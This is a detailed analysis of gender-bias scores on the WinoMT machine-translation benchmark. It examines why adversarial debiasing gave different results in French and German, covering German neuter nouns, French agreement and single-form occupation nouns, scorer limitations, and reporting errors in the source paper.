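But a masculine default doesn't usually bring ΔS so close to zero. When Manna and colleagues tested Llama 2 in Italian, it leaned about as strongly towards the masculine, but it scored 64.8% on pro-stereotypical sentences and 40.1% on anti-stereotypical ones, a ΔS of 24.7. It got the gender right for 39.5% of women in stereotypically female jobs and 9.9% of women in stereotypically male ones. A French baseline from Stafanovičs and colleagues had a ΔG of 29.8, slightly higher than the German system's here, and a ΔS of 11.8. The German SYSTRAN system that Stanovsky and colleagues tested also had a higher ΔG, and its ΔS was about 10.

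So the German baseline is unusual even for a system with a strong masculine default. It may have spread its few feminine forms almost evenly across occupations, or this training run may have been a fluke. The published scores aren't enough to tell which. Separate accuracy scores for women in stereotypically male and female jobs would help, as would a second training run.

Both variants raised accuracy more in German than in French. The gender direction raised it by 19.0 points in German and 11.4 in French, and the pronoun rule raised it by 25.2 points in German and 9.4 in French. This difference most needs an explanation, because it is harder to attribute to the starting points when both baselines were at about 53.6%.

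Even here, the German figures for the pronoun rule are odd. An accuracy of 78.9% means the system gave about 3,068 of the 3,888 people the right gender. Suppose the scorer read every noun as masculine or feminine, so that all the neutral items counted as wrong. ΔG would be highest if the system got all the men right and made all its remaining errors on women. About 68% of the women would then be right, which gives a masculine F1 of 86, a feminine F1 of 81 and a ΔG of only about 5. If the neutral items came out mostly masculine, as seems likely, ΔG would be even lower.

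The reported ΔG of 10 could arise if the scorer classified many of the nouns as neuter or could not classify them at all. In the German systems that Kocmi and colleagues scored in 2020, only about 1.5% of cases could not be classified, which would not be enough to produce this value. Either this system produced more neuter or unclassifiable nouns than usual, or one of the two published figures is wrong.

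### Differences in training and errors in reporting

The amount of training varied among the six systems. Fleisig and Fellbaum tried one to five epochs (passes through the training data) for each system and chose the number by hand, using results on separate development sentences. Four systems had two epochs, the French system with the gender direction had one, and the German baseline had three.

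Choosing the number of epochs separately for each system is a reasonable way to get a good version of each, but it makes the systems harder to compare. The French gender-direction system, which did best on every bias measure, had half as much fine-tuning as its French competitor. The German baseline had 50% more than either of the German systems compared with it. The extra epoch might have strengthened the baseline's masculine default or lowered its BLEU score, and the results don't rule this out.

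Fleisig and Fellbaum also report no repeated runs. Fine-tuning involves chance, for example in the order of the training sentences, so a second run of the same system would give somewhat different scores, and we can't tell from one run how different. BLEU scores on the development sentences were within 1 point of those on the test sentences for every system, but this only shows that the choice of sentences mattered little, not how much scores vary between runs.

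In French, the gender direction led by only 2.0 points on accuracy and 2.1 on ΔG, and another run could plausibly reverse either lead. Its 5.9-point lead on ΔS is firmer. In German, the variants were 6.2 points apart on accuracy, 7.6 on ΔG and 6.5 on ΔS. The choice of test sentences alone creates a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points for a difference between two ΔS values. The ΔS gaps in both languages exceed that margin, but not by much.

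The gender direction therefore seems to have done at least as well as the pronoun rule in French, though it was not clearly better on every measure. The German results still differ, because the pronoun rule was much more accurate there.

The paper also contains some errors in its figures. In the abstract, Fleisig and Fellbaum give the reduction in ΔG as 86% for German and 91% for French, but their table implies the reverse:

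German: (27.5 − 2.4) / 27.5 = 91%

French: (18.8 − 2.7) / 18.8 = 86%

The main text gives the French ΔG after debiasing as 2.0, while the table gives 2.7. The table is probably right, since a ΔG of 2.0 would be an 89% reduction, which matches neither percentage. These slips don't change which variant was best.

A footnote contains a more misleading error. It compares the results with those of Stafanovičs and colleagues, who gave their translation systems a tag for each person's gender. For French, the footnote uses the ΔS of 10.1 from the version that got its tags from a coreference program. For German, it uses the ΔS of 1.7 from the version that got its tags from the test's own answers. This makes German look much less prone to stereotyping than French, but German's ΔS with the coreference program was 11.1, similar to the French score.

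### The neuter suggestion and other possible causes

Fleisig and Fellbaum suggest that linguistic differences "such as the existence of a neuter gender in German" are one possible reason for the different results. They did not test this, but they recommend tests on more languages. They also tried Czech, which has a neuter too, with about a tenth as much training data, but the translations were too poor for the experiment to be useful.

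With only two languages, the experiment can't separate the effect of the neuter from that of other differences between French and German, such as how often each language marks gender. Dayanik and Padó (2021), in *Disentangling Document Topic and Author Gender in Multiple Languages*, used adversarial debiasing on transcripts of 1,518 TED talks in German, Spanish, French and Turkish, but they trained models to classify the talks rather than translate them.

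In one experiment, the classifier identified a talk's topic and the adversary guessed the speaker's gender. The gap in F1 between talks by men and by women fell from 4.0 to 0.4 points in German and from 3.5 to 2.0 in French. With the tasks swapped, the classifier identified the speaker's gender and the adversary guessed the topic. In French, the gap between topics fell from 1.0 to 0 with no loss of overall performance. In German, the gap rose from 6.0 to 8.4, and the overall F1 fell from 70.8 to 68.0.

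Dayanik and Padó attribute the difference to how explicitly each language marks the speaker's gender. A woman who says where she was born writes "je suis née" in French, with an extra -e, but the German "ich wurde geboren" is the same for everyone. The French classifier could therefore recognise gender from grammar, while the German one relied more on topics that men or women discussed more often. When the adversary made topics harder to use, the German classifier had fewer other cues. The same could apply to a translation model, although the experiment doesn't test that.

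Another possible explanation is how a model splits words into pieces. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tested methods that remove gender information from a translation model's word vectors. On the anti-stereotypical sentences of WinoMT, the best setting raised accuracy by about 4 points in German and 3 in Hebrew, but hardly at all in Russian. In German, 83% of the profession words were single pieces, compared with 65% in Hebrew and 59% in Russian, and debiasing worked best when it changed only single-piece words. German had the largest gain and Russian the smallest, although both languages have a neuter gender.

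## What German's neuter can and cannot explain

German has several common neuter nouns for people, but hardly any of them name an occupation, and WinoMT identifies most of its people by occupation. The neuter can therefore have little direct effect on a German WinoMT score.

German's neuter could still have an indirect effect, though Fleisig and Fellbaum don't specify what kind of effect they had in mind. The scorer could label a person as neuter and count that as an error. Masculine and neuter also share some forms, which could make it less clear that a person is a man. Neuter nouns for things could also change how often "er" and "sie" refer to people in the training text.

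### Neuter nouns for people

Some neuter nouns can refer to a person of any gender, such as "das Kind" ("the child"), "das Mitglied" ("the member") and "das Opfer" ("the victim"). "Das Mädchen" ("the girl") is neuter although it refers only to girls. *Less than one percent* (2024), an article on gender-inclusive German, explains that German assigns gender by a mix of meaning and form. The diminutive endings -chen and -lein make any noun neuter, whatever its meaning, so "die Tochter" ("the daughter") becomes "das Töchterchen" and "der Sohn" ("the son") becomes "das Söhnchen".

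However, nouns that can refer to a person of any gender are not always neuter. Binanzer et al. (2022) give an example from each grammatical gender: "der Mensch" ("the human being") is masculine, "die Person" is feminine and "das Kind" is neuter.

Most German occupation nouns come in masculine and feminine pairs. The masculine often adds -er to a verb stem, and the feminine adds -in to the masculine. For example, "entwickeln" ("to develop") gives "der Entwickler" and "die Entwicklerin", but there is no neuter "das Entwickler". Other pairs change the last part of the word, like "Feuerwehrmann" and "Feuerwehrfrau" for firefighters. The 288 WinoMT sentences that Kappl translated into German use only masculine and feminine nouns for the people in them.

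There are a few exceptions. A system could translate "housekeeper" as "das Zimmermädchen" ("the chambermaid") or "chief" as "das Oberhaupt" ("the head"). WinoMT also includes roles that aren't occupations, such as the guests, witnesses and taxpayers that Kocmi and colleagues mention. These roles come from the half of the Winogender sentences that test the other participant. Those sentences make up only 9% of WinoMT, and many of the roles also have paired nouns, such as "Zeuge" and "Zeugin" for a witness.

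### How often German translations use a neutral noun

In *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Troles and Schmid (2021) sorted German translations of the 3,168 WinoBias sentences, which make up 81% of WinoMT. Three commercial systems produced the translations in July 2020.

Troles and Schmid listed the feminine, masculine, neutral and wrong German translations of each occupation instead of relying on a morphological analyser, and they judged ambiguous cases by hand. They also checked 1,995 translations of longer versions of the sentences and found no misclassifications.

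| System (2020) | Right gender | Wrong gender | Neutral noun | Wrong or unclear noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 2,596 (81.9%) | 421 (13.3%) | 75 (2.4%) | 76 (2.4%) |
| Microsoft Translator | 2,281 (72.0%) | 628 (19.8%) | 77 (2.4%) | 182 (5.7%) |
| Google Translate | 2,125 (67.1%) | 816 (25.8%) | 53 (1.7%) | 174 (5.5%) |

Neutral nouns were rare, and became rarer (between 1.1% and 1.7%) when Troles and Schmid added an adjective such as "eminent" or "brunette" before the occupation.

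A neutral noun also isn't necessarily neuter. In one of their examples, DeepL translated "the cleaner" as "die Reinigungskraft", a feminine noun for a cleaner of any gender. The share of neuter nouns is therefore probably below 2.4%. Even if every noun in the last two columns were neuter, the share would be only 4.8% for DeepL, 7.2% for Google and 8.2% for Microsoft.

### When the scorer reads a person as neuter

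The scorer can read a noun as neuter because the noun is neuter or because the morphological analyser makes a mistake. Stanovsky and colleagues don't explain how their program counts these readings. For a man or a woman, a neuter reading must count as an error, since it matches neither label. For the 240 people whose pronoun is "they", it could count as correct if the program treats neuter as neutral.

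Suppose a system translates 100 men and 100 women perfectly, but the scorer reads 10% of them as neuter regardless of gender. It then finds 90 men and 90 women with the right gender, so accuracy is 90%. Everyone it reads as masculine is a man, so masculine precision is 100%, recall is 90% and F1 is 94.7%. The feminine figures are identical, so ΔG is 0. A gap appears only if the neuter readings affect one gender more than the other:

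| People the scorer reads as neuter | Accuracy | Masculine F1 | Feminine F1 | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of everyone | 90 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 0 |
| 10% of men only | 95 | 94.7 | 100 | −5.3 |
| 10% of women only | 95 | 100 | 94.7 | 5.3 |

An existing gap hardly changes either. For the hypothetical system that translates 75% of people as masculine regardless of context, the same 10% would lower accuracy from 50% to 45%, but ΔG only from 26.7 to 26.4.

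If the scorer read some men and women as neuter, that would have lowered the German score, so it can't explain why German ended up more accurate than French in the 2022 experiment. If the scorer had read 10% of people as neuter, the true German accuracy with the pronoun rule would be about 88% rather than 78.9%, and German's lead would be larger.

A neuter reading could raise the score only for people referred to as "they". They make up 6.2% of the test, so they could add at most 6.2 points. German led French by 7.8 points with the gender direction and by 16.0 with the pronoun rule, so neuter readings could not account for the whole lead in either case. They would also require neuter nouns for these people, which German lacks for most occupations.

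Neuter readings could still have affected how much each system improved. If the German baseline produced many neuter nouns and debiasing replaced them with correct masculine or feminine ones, German accuracy would have risen for a reason that doesn't apply to French. With the pronoun rule, accuracy rose 15.8 points more in German than in French. To explain the whole gap, the share of sentences with neuter readings would have had to fall by about 16 percentage points, roughly twice the highest share that Troles and Schmid's counts allow. T5 may have produced more odd nouns than the commercial systems did, but the difference would have to be very large.

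The one hint of neuter readings is the German ΔG of 10.0 with the pronoun rule, which is oddly high for that system's accuracy. Such readings could account for it in two ways, assuming that the system got every man right and made few of the "they" people feminine:

- If neuter readings always count as errors, the scorer must have found neither a masculine nor a feminine noun in about 460 sentences, or 12% of the test.
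- If they count as correct for people with "they", it would be enough for the scorer to read about 225 of those 240 people as neuter.

Both seem unlikely for ordinary German, which makes an error in the published figures more plausible. Counting the neuter readings would settle the question.

### Forms that masculine and neuter share

German articles change with case, and masculine and neuter have several forms in common. Feminine and neuter share none in the singular.

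| Role in the sentence | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | der, ein | das, ein | die, eine |
| Direct object | den, einen | das, ein | die, eine |
| Indirect object | dem, einem | dem, einem | der, einer |
| Possession | des, eines | des, eines | der, einer |

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) gives two German translations of a sentence about a European commissioner that show how masculine and neuter forms overlap. One uses the masculine "dem Herrn Kommissar", followed by "er". The other uses the neuter "dem Kommissionsmitglied" ("the member of the Commission"), followed by "es". Both use the article "dem", and the possessive "sein" can mean "his" or "its".

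In German training data, "ein", "dem" and "sein" therefore appear with men, children and objects, which makes these words weaker evidence of a man than they would be without the neuter. For most occupations, the noun itself also shows the gender. "Dem Entwickler" ("the developer") can only be masculine, and the feminine is "der Entwicklerin". The overlap matters more for nouns made from adjectives or participles, such as "Angestellte" ("employee"), where gender is harder to tell without the article.

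In the 2022 experiment, accuracy rose more in German than in French. If shared forms made gender harder for the adversary to guess, debiasing should have worked less well in German, so any such effect must have been small or outweighed by something else. If the adversary worked only on the English side of the model, there was no such effect.

Shared forms could also cause the scorer to label men as neuter more often than women, which would push ΔG below 0. The German results of Kocmi and colleagues show little sign of this. The scorer found no gender for nearly equal shares of men (1.61%) and women (1.38%), although these figures may not include neuter labels. Only one system across their four target languages had a negative ΔG, and it was a German one (−1.9).

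That negative value can be explained without the neuter. If a system gets the gender of every man and woman right but makes all 240 people referred to as "they" masculine, its masculine precision falls to 88.4%, its masculine F1 is 93.8% and its ΔG is −6.2.

### Nouns for things

German pronouns for things follow the gender of the noun. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a review of tests that depend on working out what a pronoun refers to, gives an example in which "it" becomes "sie" for a shovel ("die Schaufel") and "er" for a rake ("der Rechen"). Many uses of "er" and "sie" in training text therefore refer to things rather than people, which could weaken the link a model learns between these pronouns and a person's gender.

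But the neuter should reduce this problem in German. "Das Messer" (the knife) is neuter, so its pronoun is "es", and nouns like it leave "er" and "sie" with fewer objects to refer to. French has no neuter, so every object is "il" or "elle". If object nouns do weaken the link, it should be weaker in French than in German, other things being equal.

This is the only one of the three indirect effects that would clearly favour German, so it is the most promising version of Fleisig and Fellbaum's suggestion, but it is still speculative. The effect also depends on how often pronouns refer to things in each language, as well as on how many classes the language has. It would not explain why one debiasing variant did better in French and the other in German.

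The nearest evidence comes from Wino-X, a test set for translation from English into French, German and Russian. According to the same review, Wino-X found that systems were more likely to make a noun wrongly masculine than wrongly feminine, even when it referred to a thing. A preference for masculine forms can therefore affect words unrelated to a person's gender. The finding doesn't show whether a neuter class weakens or strengthens that preference.

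### Agreement after "das Mädchen"

Nouns such as "Mädchen" cause a different problem, because the words that refer back to them can follow either the noun or the person. Linguists call them hybrid nouns. For "The girl who called the doctor was tired because she had slept badly", German allows two translations:

- "Das Mädchen, das den Arzt anrief, war müde, weil **es** schlecht geschlafen hatte."
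- "Das Mädchen, das den Arzt anrief, war müde, weil **sie** schlecht geschlafen hatte."

The article "das" has to be neuter, and the relative pronoun (the second "das") normally is too. The later pronoun can be "es", which matches the noun, or "sie", which matches the girl. Hübner's *Genus und Sexus im Konflikt* identifies two influences on the choice: the distance between the noun and the pronoun, and the type of word that has to agree.

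Hübner, in *The effects of modality on gender agreement conflicts in German*, examined 1,628 cases in German web texts and found that 88% followed the person's gender rather than the noun's neuter. The neuter appeared mainly in relative pronouns and similar positions closely tied to the noun. The texts were informal, so the share following the person's gender could be lower in newspapers or parliamentary speeches. De Vogelaer et al. describe German as more conservative than Dutch, where a neuter pronoun for a girl is rare.

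A simple scorer doesn't work for such sentences. WinoMT's scorer would check only "Mädchen", classify it as neuter and mark a good translation as wrong. Checking the pronoun as well wouldn't solve the problem, because the pronoun can be "es", to match the noun, or "sie", to match the girl, and a scorer that accepted only one would reject the other. If the sentence continued with "seine Tasche" ("its bag"), the scorer might even classify the girl as male, because "seine" also means "his".

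The morphological analyser can't resolve this, because it reports only the gender of a word. A scorer would need a separate list of hybrid nouns, with the gender of the person and the forms German accepts in each position. Kocmi and colleagues made similar lists of occupation nouns for Czech and Polish, so this is feasible. The list would change few WinoMT scores, but it would matter for a test set with more girls.

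### Gender-fair German

German nouns such as the neuter "Kind" and the feminine "Person" leave a person's gender open because of their meaning, not their grammatical gender. A writer therefore can't make "Entwickler" gender-neutral by putting "das" in front of it.

Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher (2024), in *Building Bridges*, describe four approaches that German writers use instead:

- **Neutral wording.** Writers choose nouns such as "Person", passive sentences, or participles such as "Studierende" ("people who are studying") in place of "Studenten".
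- **Inclusive characters.** A star, colon or underscore joins the masculine and feminine forms, as in "der\*die Leser\*in" ("the reader").
- **Neutral characters or endings.** An "x", for example, replaces the gendered endings, as in "dix Lesx".
- **New gender systems.** These add a fourth gender with its own articles, pronouns and endings, as in "dens Lesens".

The first two are the most common. Participles work best in the plural, because the singular still needs a masculine or feminine article ("der Studierende", "die Studierende").

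Language tools also distinguish these forms from the neuter. In 2026, Kupietz released *conllu-gender*, an experimental program that adds grammatical labels to gender-fair German. Where appropriate, it labels a word as feminine, masculine and non-binary at once.

Saunders and Byrne had already observed in 2020 that none of WinoMT's target languages had a widely accepted non-binary form. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne therefore invented placeholders in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (2020). They translated "the trainer finished their work" as "DEF TrainerW_END beendete PRP Arbeit", with stand-ins for the article, the noun ending and the possessive. They also made a version of WinoMT of 1,826 sentences, all using "they". Kocmi and colleagues removed the "they" sentences from their Czech and Polish tests because the neuter in those languages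 doesn't provide gender-neutral occupation nouns either.

Lardelli and colleagues tested how often translation systems use gender-fair German. They gave eight systems, including Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4, a list of 115 English nouns for people. When singular nouns were translated on their own, 93% to 96% of the translations were masculine, 2% to 4% were feminine, and at most 2% were neutral or inclusive. One of the few neutral translations was "Neuling" for "newcomer", a grammatically masculine noun that German speakers use for people of any gender.

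They then examined translations of 433 passages from Wikipedia and the European Parliament where people's gender was unspecified or mixed. Context helped only a little. DeepL and GPT-3.5 used masculine forms about 85% of the time and neutral forms about 15%, mostly where a neutral plural was already common. Feminine and inclusive forms made up about 1%.

These results are for systems from 2024 or earlier. In 2025, Savoldi and colleagues tested five newer open models on mGeNTE, which has 1,500 European Parliament sentences for translation into each of German, Spanish, Italian and Greek. Half of the sentences specify a person's gender and half leave it open. The models had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly.

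The models were good at labelling sentences in every language, but much less reliable at writing neutral translations. Several models often labelled a sentence as neutral and then wrote a gendered translation. More detailed instructions helped, especially with the larger models.

Greek and Italian had lower rates of correct neutral translations than German and Spanish. A neuter class does not explain this ranking by itself, since German and Greek have one, while Spanish and Italian have only masculine and feminine nouns. Greek translations were also worse in general, which may have hidden some benefit of the neuter. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that the higher German scores may reflect how widely German speakers have adopted inclusive language, though they did not test this.

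## How French agreement and single-form nouns affect the score

French grammar probably lowers a system's WinoMT score, mainly because the scoring program can't always find a person's gender in a correct French translation. Agreement seems to lower the score less, because translation systems usually keep a noun and the words around it in the same gender, even when that gender is wrong.

### How one gender choice spreads

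In French, a past participle after "être" ("to be") agrees with the person noun, as articles and adjectives do. In "The new mechanic arrived late because she had missed the bus", only "she" shows that the mechanic is a woman. The French translation, "**La nouvelle mécanicienne** est **arrivée** en retard parce qu'**elle** avait raté le bus", has five feminine words. "Raté" doesn't agree with the noun because it follows a form of "avoir" ("to have"). The German translation, "**Die** neue **Mechanikerin** kam zu spät, weil **sie** den Bus verpasst hatte", has only three feminine words.

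If a system starts the French sentence with "Le", the adjective, noun and participle will probably be masculine too. The pronoun then either agrees with them ("il") or doesn't ("elle"). WinoMT counts either version as one error.

Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens*, measured how often such mismatches occur. They marked 293 agreement chains, groups of words that must share a gender, in French translations of TED talks and tested two small speech translation systems, one that outputs word pieces and one that outputs single characters.

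When the word-piece system produced a chain that matched the reference translation, the whole chain was in the right gender in 67.9% of cases, in the wrong gender in 31.0%, and in mixed genders in 1.2%. The character system's figures were 76.7%, 22.3% and 1.0%. Only 30% to 50% of the chains matched the reference, but annotators checked the others by hand and found just three more with mixed genders. In one mixed chain, a system translated "this inventor" as "cette inventeur", with a feminine article and a masculine noun.

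So a wrong choice usually spreads through the whole phrase. The systems made 40% to 46% of the feminine chains entirely masculine.

Accuracy also depended on the type of word:

| French words | Word pieces: feminine | Word pieces: masculine | Characters: feminine | Characters: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 16.4 | 93.5 | 27.4 | 95.3 |
| Descriptive adjectives | 50.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 | 81.4 |
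| Verbs | 51.3 | 79.8 | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Nouns had by far the lowest feminine accuracy. They made up only 18% of the gender-marked French words in the test, but they are the words WinoMT scores. A debiasing method that improved only adjectives and participles would therefore not raise the WinoMT score. Savoldi and colleagues didn't test German, so it is unclear whether the gap between nouns and other words is as wide in German.

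Agreement is harder when there is no noun to match, as in "je suis née" ("I was born"), because the correct form depends on the speaker's gender. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that tags giving the speaker's gender improved translations, but not consistently in French. The tags also changed word choice, which was not their purpose.

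### French occupation nouns

How easily the scorer can find a woman's gender depends on the noun:

| Type of noun | Man | Woman | Likely result for a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two forms | l'infirmier | l'infirmière | The noun shows her gender |
| One form, after "le" or "la" | le journaliste | la journaliste | Readable if the scorer uses the article |
| One form, after "l'" | l'analyste | l'analyste | Nothing in the phrase shows her gender |
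| Traditionally masculine only | le médecin | le médecin, la médecin | "Le médecin" counts as wrong |
| Competing feminine forms | l'auteur | l'auteure, l'autrice | Readable if the analyser knows the form |

The articles "le" and "la" both become "l'" before a vowel. This does no harm with "infirmière" ("nurse"), which is feminine anyway, but it is a problem when a noun has the same form for both genders. *Biais de genre dans un système de traduction automatique neuronale* (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "L'analyste se dirigea vers la caissière car elle devait faire un dépôt" ("The analyst went over to the cashier because she had to make a deposit"). The translation is good if the analyst is a woman, but the scorer can't determine her gender from "l'analyste". "Une analyste" would show it, but WinoMT's sentences mostly use "the".

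It is hard to decide which translation is correct for nouns that traditionally have only a masculine form. Stanovsky and colleagues give "soldat" ("soldier") as a noun with no feminine. Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025), in *FairTranslate*, reject the wider claim that French lacks feminine job titles, because the language has formed them easily since its earliest texts. Some people do write "la soldate" or "la médecin", but such forms can be too rare in the training data for a system to use them.

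Chagas López, Hilß and Müller report in *Neural machine translation and a queer perspective on gender bias* that feminine job titles have spread over the past 30 years, but that the French Academy approved some of them only in 2019. Fleisig and Fellbaum fine-tuned their systems on a 2014 corpus, which probably contains fewer of these titles than current French does.

A masculine noun followed by a feminine pronoun isn't always a mistake in French. Writers who treat "médecin" as masculine can call a woman "le médecin" and then use "elle". WinoMT marks this as wrong, just as it does "le mécanicien" followed by "elle".

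Competing feminine forms cause more problems for software than for readers. Fleisig and Fellbaum's debiased system produced "la développeure" rather than the more usual "développeuse". A morphological analyser that doesn't recognise a rarer form may get its gender wrong, especially after "l'", which doesn't show gender.

### How many translations the scorer cannot read

These noun types are common in French. In *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) built test sentences from a long list of French occupations. Both the article and the noun showed gender in 53.0% of the sentences, only the article in 24.2%, only the noun in 14.9%, and neither in 7.9%.

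WinoMT uses fewer occupations. The large majority of its sentences come from WinoBias, and these cover only 40 occupations. Seven of the 40 usually have a single-form translation in French: "analyste", "bibliothécaire" (librarian), "comptable" (accountant), "concierge" (janitor), "garde" (guard), "réceptionniste" and "secrétaire". Only "analyste" begins with a vowel.

If each occupation is tested equally often, the scorer can't determine the gender in about 2.5% of correct WinoBias translations when it can use "le" and "la", or 17.5% when it can't. Two more nouns, "médecin" and "shérif", are traditionally masculine. If they are treated as masculine even when they refer to women, another 2.5% of translations would count as errors. The highest possible accuracy would then be between 80% and 95%. This estimate is rough because a system can avoid some of these nouns, for example by translating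 "guard" as "gardienne".

Published results also suggest that unreadable translations are much more common in French than in German:

- **French, commercial systems.** Kappl's scores with and without unreadable cases imply that the scorer couldn't read about 10% of DeepL's translations and 12% of Google's.
- **French, SYSTRAN and two research systems.** Wisniewski and colleagues report that the scorer failed on several hundred of about 3,880 translations for each system, and on nearly 900 (23%) for one of the research systems.
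- **German.** Kocmi and colleagues found that about 1.5% of cases were unreadable.

Grammar doesn't account for all the French failures. Wisniewski and colleagues also mention alignment mistakes, analyser errors and very poor translations. But results from Stafanovičs and colleagues suggest that the highest achievable accuracy is also lower in French. When they gave their systems each person's correct gender, accuracy was 7.5 points lower in French than in German.

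### What this means for the 2022 results

Fleisig and Fellbaum don't report how many translations the scorer couldn't read. The table below shows their accuracy scores with these translations left out, assuming they make up 11% of the total in French and 1.5% in German. Each adjusted score is the reported score divided by the readable share, so 64.9% in French becomes 64.9 / 0.89 = 72.9%.

| System | French, reported | German, reported | French, adjusted | German, adjusted |
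|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.5 | 53.7 | 60.1 | 54.5 |
| Gender direction | 64.9 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| Pronoun rule | 62.9 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 80.1 |

With the gender direction, the French and German systems would be almost equally accurate, so French grammar and its effect on the scorer could explain most of the difference between their final scores. But the French baseline would also have been more accurate than the German one, rather than equal to it.

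The adjustment doesn't explain why debiasing helped more in German. With the gender direction, the adjusted gain is 12.8 points in French and 19.3 in German. With the pronoun rule, it is 10.6 and 25.6. Even if the scorer couldn't read 23% of the French translations, the French gains would be 14.8 and 12.2 points, still below the German gains.

It also doesn't explain why the gender direction was more accurate in French and the pronoun rule was more accurate in German. Dividing both French scores by the same number can't change which is higher. The order could change only if one variant produced more unreadable translations than the other, for instance by using more unusual feminine forms.

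As with neuter readings in German, nouns whose gender the analyser can't read noticeably change ΔG only if they affect one gender more than the other. "Analyste" is the same for men and women, so it affects both equally, but a feminine form that the analyser doesn't know affects only women. After debiasing with the gender direction, the French ΔG was only 2.7, so there is little sign that the scorer missed many more women than men.

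### Where a translation model keeps gender information

An adversary can only work if it can find gender in the model's internal representation. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*, investigated where that information is, using translation from French into English. Their 3,394 sentences all followed one pattern:

- French: [article] [occupation] a terminé son travail.
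- English: The [occupation] has finished [his/her] work.

The French "son" doesn't show the worker's gender, so a system has to get the gender from the article or the occupation noun. The researchers' own small system translated "son" as "her" for 33.3% of women when both the article and the noun showed gender ("la traductrice") and for 31.6% when only the article did ("la journaliste"). When only the noun did ("l'actrice"), the figure fell to 7.2%. The system seems to have relied heavily on the article. The European Commission's eTranslation got more than 91% right in all three cases, so a good system can get the gender right even when the article is "l'".

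Wisniewski and colleagues also tested translation from English into French. Their system chose the right article in 55.8% of sentences and the right noun in 29.1%, compared with 81.1% and 57.8% for eTranslation. The noun scores understate how often the gender was right, because a noun counted only if it also named the correct occupation. Nearly 30% of the occupation nouns never appeared in their system's training data.

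Wisniewski and colleagues used probing to find the gender information. They trained a simple classifier to predict the worker's gender from the vector that the French-to-English model had built for one word. The classifier was right 90.0% of the time with the final encoder vector for "son" and 86.4% with the vector for the full stop, although neither marks the worker's gender. It did no better than chance when they gave it random labels, so the high scores reflect gender information that had spread to these vectors.

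Accuracy was higher when more words marked gender. When Wisniewski and colleagues replaced the article with "chaque" ("each"), which has one form for both genders, accuracy with the vector for "son" fell to 70.4%. When they instead added the adjective "français", which marks gender, it rose to 99.7%.

A probe can show that information is present but not whether the model uses it, so Wisniewski and colleagues replaced the vector for "son" with one from a sentence about a female pharmacist. The share of translations with "her" rose only from 13.4% to 17.3%. With a vector from a sentence about a postman, the share was 13.8%. The model could evidently get the gender from other words.

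These experiments suggest that removing gender from one word, or masking the pronouns, still leaves plenty of gender information for an adversary to detect. Longer French agreement chains could make gender easier to detect, but they also give the model more places to remove it from, so it is hard to predict whether adversarial debiasing should work better in French or in German. The probing results also come from translating out of French, whereas Fleisig and Fellbaum translated into French.

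As a different remedy, Wisniewski and colleagues penalised the French-to-English model more heavily during training for choosing the wrong possessive. When the article was "la", accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, but only to about 35%. It hardly changed when the article was "le".

### Tests of adjective agreement

Adjectives can also reveal or hide a person's gender. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) tested 21 systems on adjectives in dialogue, comparing sentences such as "You're stubborn" said to a man with sentences that left the person's gender open. The target languages were Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. Spanish is the closest of these to French because, like French, it has only masculine and feminine nouns.

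Even when the English gave the person's gender, the Spanish adjective didn't show it in 39% of cases, compared with 19% in Czech and Icelandic. Most of these adjectives have the same form for men and women, as French "triste" ("sad") does. So a scorer that checked adjectives as well as nouns would still find no gender in many correct translations.

When "I" or "you" left the gender open, most systems used masculine forms more often, and none used neutral forms noticeably more often. With singular "they", a few systems did become more neutral in Czech or Icelandic, but none did in Spanish. Although Czech and Icelandic have a neuter, only one of these systems used neuter adjectives noticeably more often, and it did so in Icelandic. The others mainly chose adjectives whose form doesn't change with gender or combined masculine and feminine endings.

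### Inclusive French

French writers can avoid the generic masculine by naming both genders ("les étudiants et les étudiantes"), combining the endings with a raised dot ("étudiant·e·s") or using the newer pronoun "iel", which blends "il" and "elle". None of these is an agreed standard. Chagas López and colleagues note that a French government equality council recommended the raised dot in 2016 but dropped the recommendation in 2023. France banned such forms from official government documents in 2017 and from schools in 2021.

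To make a French sentence fully inclusive, a translator has to change every word that agrees in gender. Jourdan and colleagues translate "This dietitian is known" as "Ce.tte diététicien.ne est reconnu.e" when the dietitian uses "they". Their dataset, FairTranslate, has 2,418 English–French sentence pairs about 62 occupations, with masculine, feminine and inclusive versions of each sentence.

They tested four language models from 2023 and 2024 on the 806 inclusive sentences and counted the translations that contained an inclusive form:

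| Model | Plain request | With instructions on bias and inclusive forms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 86 |

Even the best result was below 11%. The count may be slightly too low, because the instructions used raised dots while the listed search terms used full stops. The instructions also led Mistral and Llama 3.3 to use fewer feminine occupation nouns.

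Part of the problem was that Gemma usually treated singular "they" in the English as a plural, most often translating it as "ils". Even with instructions, it used a plural in nearly half the cases. This has little effect on WinoMT scores because few WinoMT sentences contain "they".

Models also default to the masculine when they write French without translating. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) examined six language models' answers to general requests and found generic masculines in about 73% of the answers that mentioned people.

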